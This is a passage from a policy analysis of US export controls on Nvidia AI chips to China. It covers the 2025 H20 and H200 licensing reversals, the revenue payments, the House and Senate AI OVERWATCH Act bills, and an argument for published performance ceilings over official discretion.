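The summer reversal is harder to explain that way. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, but the chip had not been Nvidia's best in April either. He also linked the resumption of sales to the talks on magnets, which American manufacturers needed. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS lifted licence requirements for chip-design software the same month, after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American companies. It adds that BIS had reportedly held back other controls during the tariff talks. Bargaining probably explains the timing, unless officials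 had secret evidence that the H20 had become less dangerous in three months.

Whether the H200 fits within a limit that keeps pace with AI hardware depends on the specification. If hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, such a limit would rise by about 28% in eight months. The H200 has only 20% more memory bandwidth than the H20, which is within that increase. But its processing performance is 6.7 times that of the H20 and the same as that of the H100, which the United States had barred from China since 2022. The gap had not changed by anything close to a factor of 6.7 since April.

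The official explanation for the sales was about American companies' position in the market and did not mention a measured gap. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controls should evolve with technology and that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". This argument could justify the sales even if the lead in computing power shrank, but the bureau did not publish an estimate of how they would affect that lead or the companies' market position.

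The payments also faced legal obstacles. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids BIS to charge for licences, so the Congressional Research Service questioned whether the government could lawfully take the 15%. For the H200, the administration used an import tariff instead. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the easier licensing policy covers only chips exported from the United States after testing by an American laboratory. A chip made in Taiwan would therefore presumably enter the United States, incur the 25% tariff, go through testing and then leave for China.

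Charging the buyer doesn't make a chip less capable, so the payment can protect a lead only if it discourages purchases or if the government spends the money on something that helps its own side. The payment also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales, which could bias its judgment of whether those sales are dangerous.

Some former officials objected that earlier administrations had refused to negotiate security controls with China. That seems only partly true, since China's treatment during the CoCom years depended heavily on diplomacy. But governments in that period set a general policy for a strategic partner, whereas the 2025 arrangement tied particular licences to revenue. The 2025 arrangement also seems to have encouraged Beijing to ask for more. The Congressional Research Service reports that China then pressed for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which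 Chinese companies need to make their own AI chips. Chinese authorities also urged companies to avoid the H20, so its value as a concession was doubtful.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

House Republicans responded to the H200 announcement with a bill that would treat chip licences more like arms sales. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, and the committee approved it 42 to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, traces the bill's procedure to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

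The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill, would require the Commerce Department to notify two committees at least 30 days before licensing advanced chips for China, Russia or a few other countries. The notice would include the application, the quantity, the buyer's name and the licence conditions. Congress could block the licence by enacting a joint resolution within those 30 days. The bill covers any data-centre chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, which includes the H20.

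Congress would find that power to block hard to use, as it does with arms sales. It would have to pass the resolution and override any veto within the 30 days, and the president can hold a bill for ten days before deciding. The advance notice would probably matter more, because officials would have to explain a sale to people who might embarrass them.

The bill also contains a comparative standard. Commerce would have to certify that the licence "will not adversely impact" the American advantage in installed computing power over the buyer's country. Suppose the United States has 1,000,000 units, China has 200,000, and an American company wants to sell China 10,000. The sale would reduce the ratio from 5 to about 4.8 and the difference from 800,000 to 790,000. A literal reading would rule out this sale and almost every other. But if the United States installed another 100,000 units in the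 same period, the ratio would rise to about 5.2, and officials might argue that the advantage had grown despite the sale. The bill does not specify which comparison to make. It also counts only chips installed in each country, which leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a different version in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps the notice and the certification but drops the joint resolution. It requires Commerce to refuse a licence for any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, or 4,800 or more if the chip was first marketed after 1 January 2026. A new data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 would therefore fail, while the older H200, at more than three times that level, could still qualify. The lower limit is meant to stop Nvidia from designing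 another chip for China just below the main limit.

The Senate bill would also cancel existing licences and make Commerce refuse each new application within one business day. The refusals would continue until two weeks after the administration had sent Congress an AI strategy. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that opposed chip sales could keep the ban by delaying the strategy, while one that wanted sales would have a strong reason to write it quickly.

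The bill split Republicans. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post accusing the bill of limiting the president's authority. The activist Laura Loomer warned that a Democratic House could use it to approve chip sales or delay Trump's restrictions. The text doesn't support her warning, because Congress could only block approvals, and the notice period would not apply to refusals. The objection Sacks endorsed was stronger, because the bill was meant to limit the president's authority.

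In July supporters got the bill into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, reports that this version shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. In his announcement, carried in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks presents the measure as a way to write Trump's H200 rule into law. Mast had proposed an amendment to the House's defence bill that kept the joint resolution, but the House passed its bill without comparable provisions.

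Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the AI OVERWATCH Act needed to be included in the final defence bill, and that the act had changed minimally. It would bar Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, from China for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Congressional leaders had not yet released the bill's text, so it was unclear whether the House's joint resolution had survived.

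### Discretion or published figures

One argument for discretion is that officials may have evidence they can't publish. If an intelligence agency learned that a particular buyer was working for the Chinese navy, a published limit on chip performance would not help, and explaining the refusal might expose the source. Officials can still share such evidence confidentially, and both versions of the bill would send the analysis behind each licence to congressional committees.

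Technology also changes faster than Congress can legislate. The Senate bill would not let Commerce revise its limits until two years after the AI strategy, and then only with a majority vote of the committee that reviews licences. Officials with discretion have not always acted quickly either, since BIS took about 18 months to restrict the H20. A fixed ceiling still lets officials refuse chips below it. Its main drawback is that they can't approve stronger ones, even if China begins to make something just as good.

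Controls are useful in bargaining, but their value is easy to exaggerate. The United States apparently got magnets in return for relaxing controls in 2025. But a president who can trade one control away will face demands for the next, and China would gain little by demanding something that only Congress can give. The Business Times describes the bills as a way to prevent future presidents from trading controls away, though an 18-month ban would do so only until about mid-2028.

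Companies can plan more easily around published figures than around open-ended standards. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use in the quarter when the government restricted the H20. Justia's *Section 2401* records that Congress found in the 1979 Act that uncertainty about export policy could hold companies back. The 2018 Act calls for controls that are "transparent, predictable, and timely".

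Numerical thresholds also make officials easier to hold to account. Anyone can check whether Commerce licensed a chip above 21,000 TPP, but people outside government have no way to tell whether a sale made a significant contribution to China's military potential, and this makes suspicion more likely. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, has pointed to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom, which he says came months before the H200 approval. The timing does not show that the gift affected the decision, but the government can't easily rule this out because it published no measurement to justify the sale.

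The claim that fixed rules resist lobbying is weaker, because companies can lobby over the figure as well as the licence. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort to remove an earlier bill by Banks, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill, and Banks says the company spent $5 million on it. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* describes a similar effort against the AI OVERWATCH Act in 2026. That effort seems to have failed partly because of a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, which was unrelated to where the limit should be. The Senate's limit of 21,000 also comes from the BIS rule, which officials seem to have fitted to particular chips. Once a figure is law, though, a company that wants to change it has to persuade Congress in public, which is harder than persuading a few officials in private.

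The best arrangement for AI chips is probably a published performance ceiling above which officials can't approve sales, with discretion to refuse sales below it. CoCom's green zone used published figures to guarantee approval of weaker goods, and a government could combine the two. The ceiling should expire, because any figure will become obsolete. If hardware keeps improving at its recent pace, the best chips will be about 70% faster after 18 months, which is tolerable, but about six times as fast after five years. By then, a ceiling set by Congress would be blocking sales of chips that hardly anyone still wanted.
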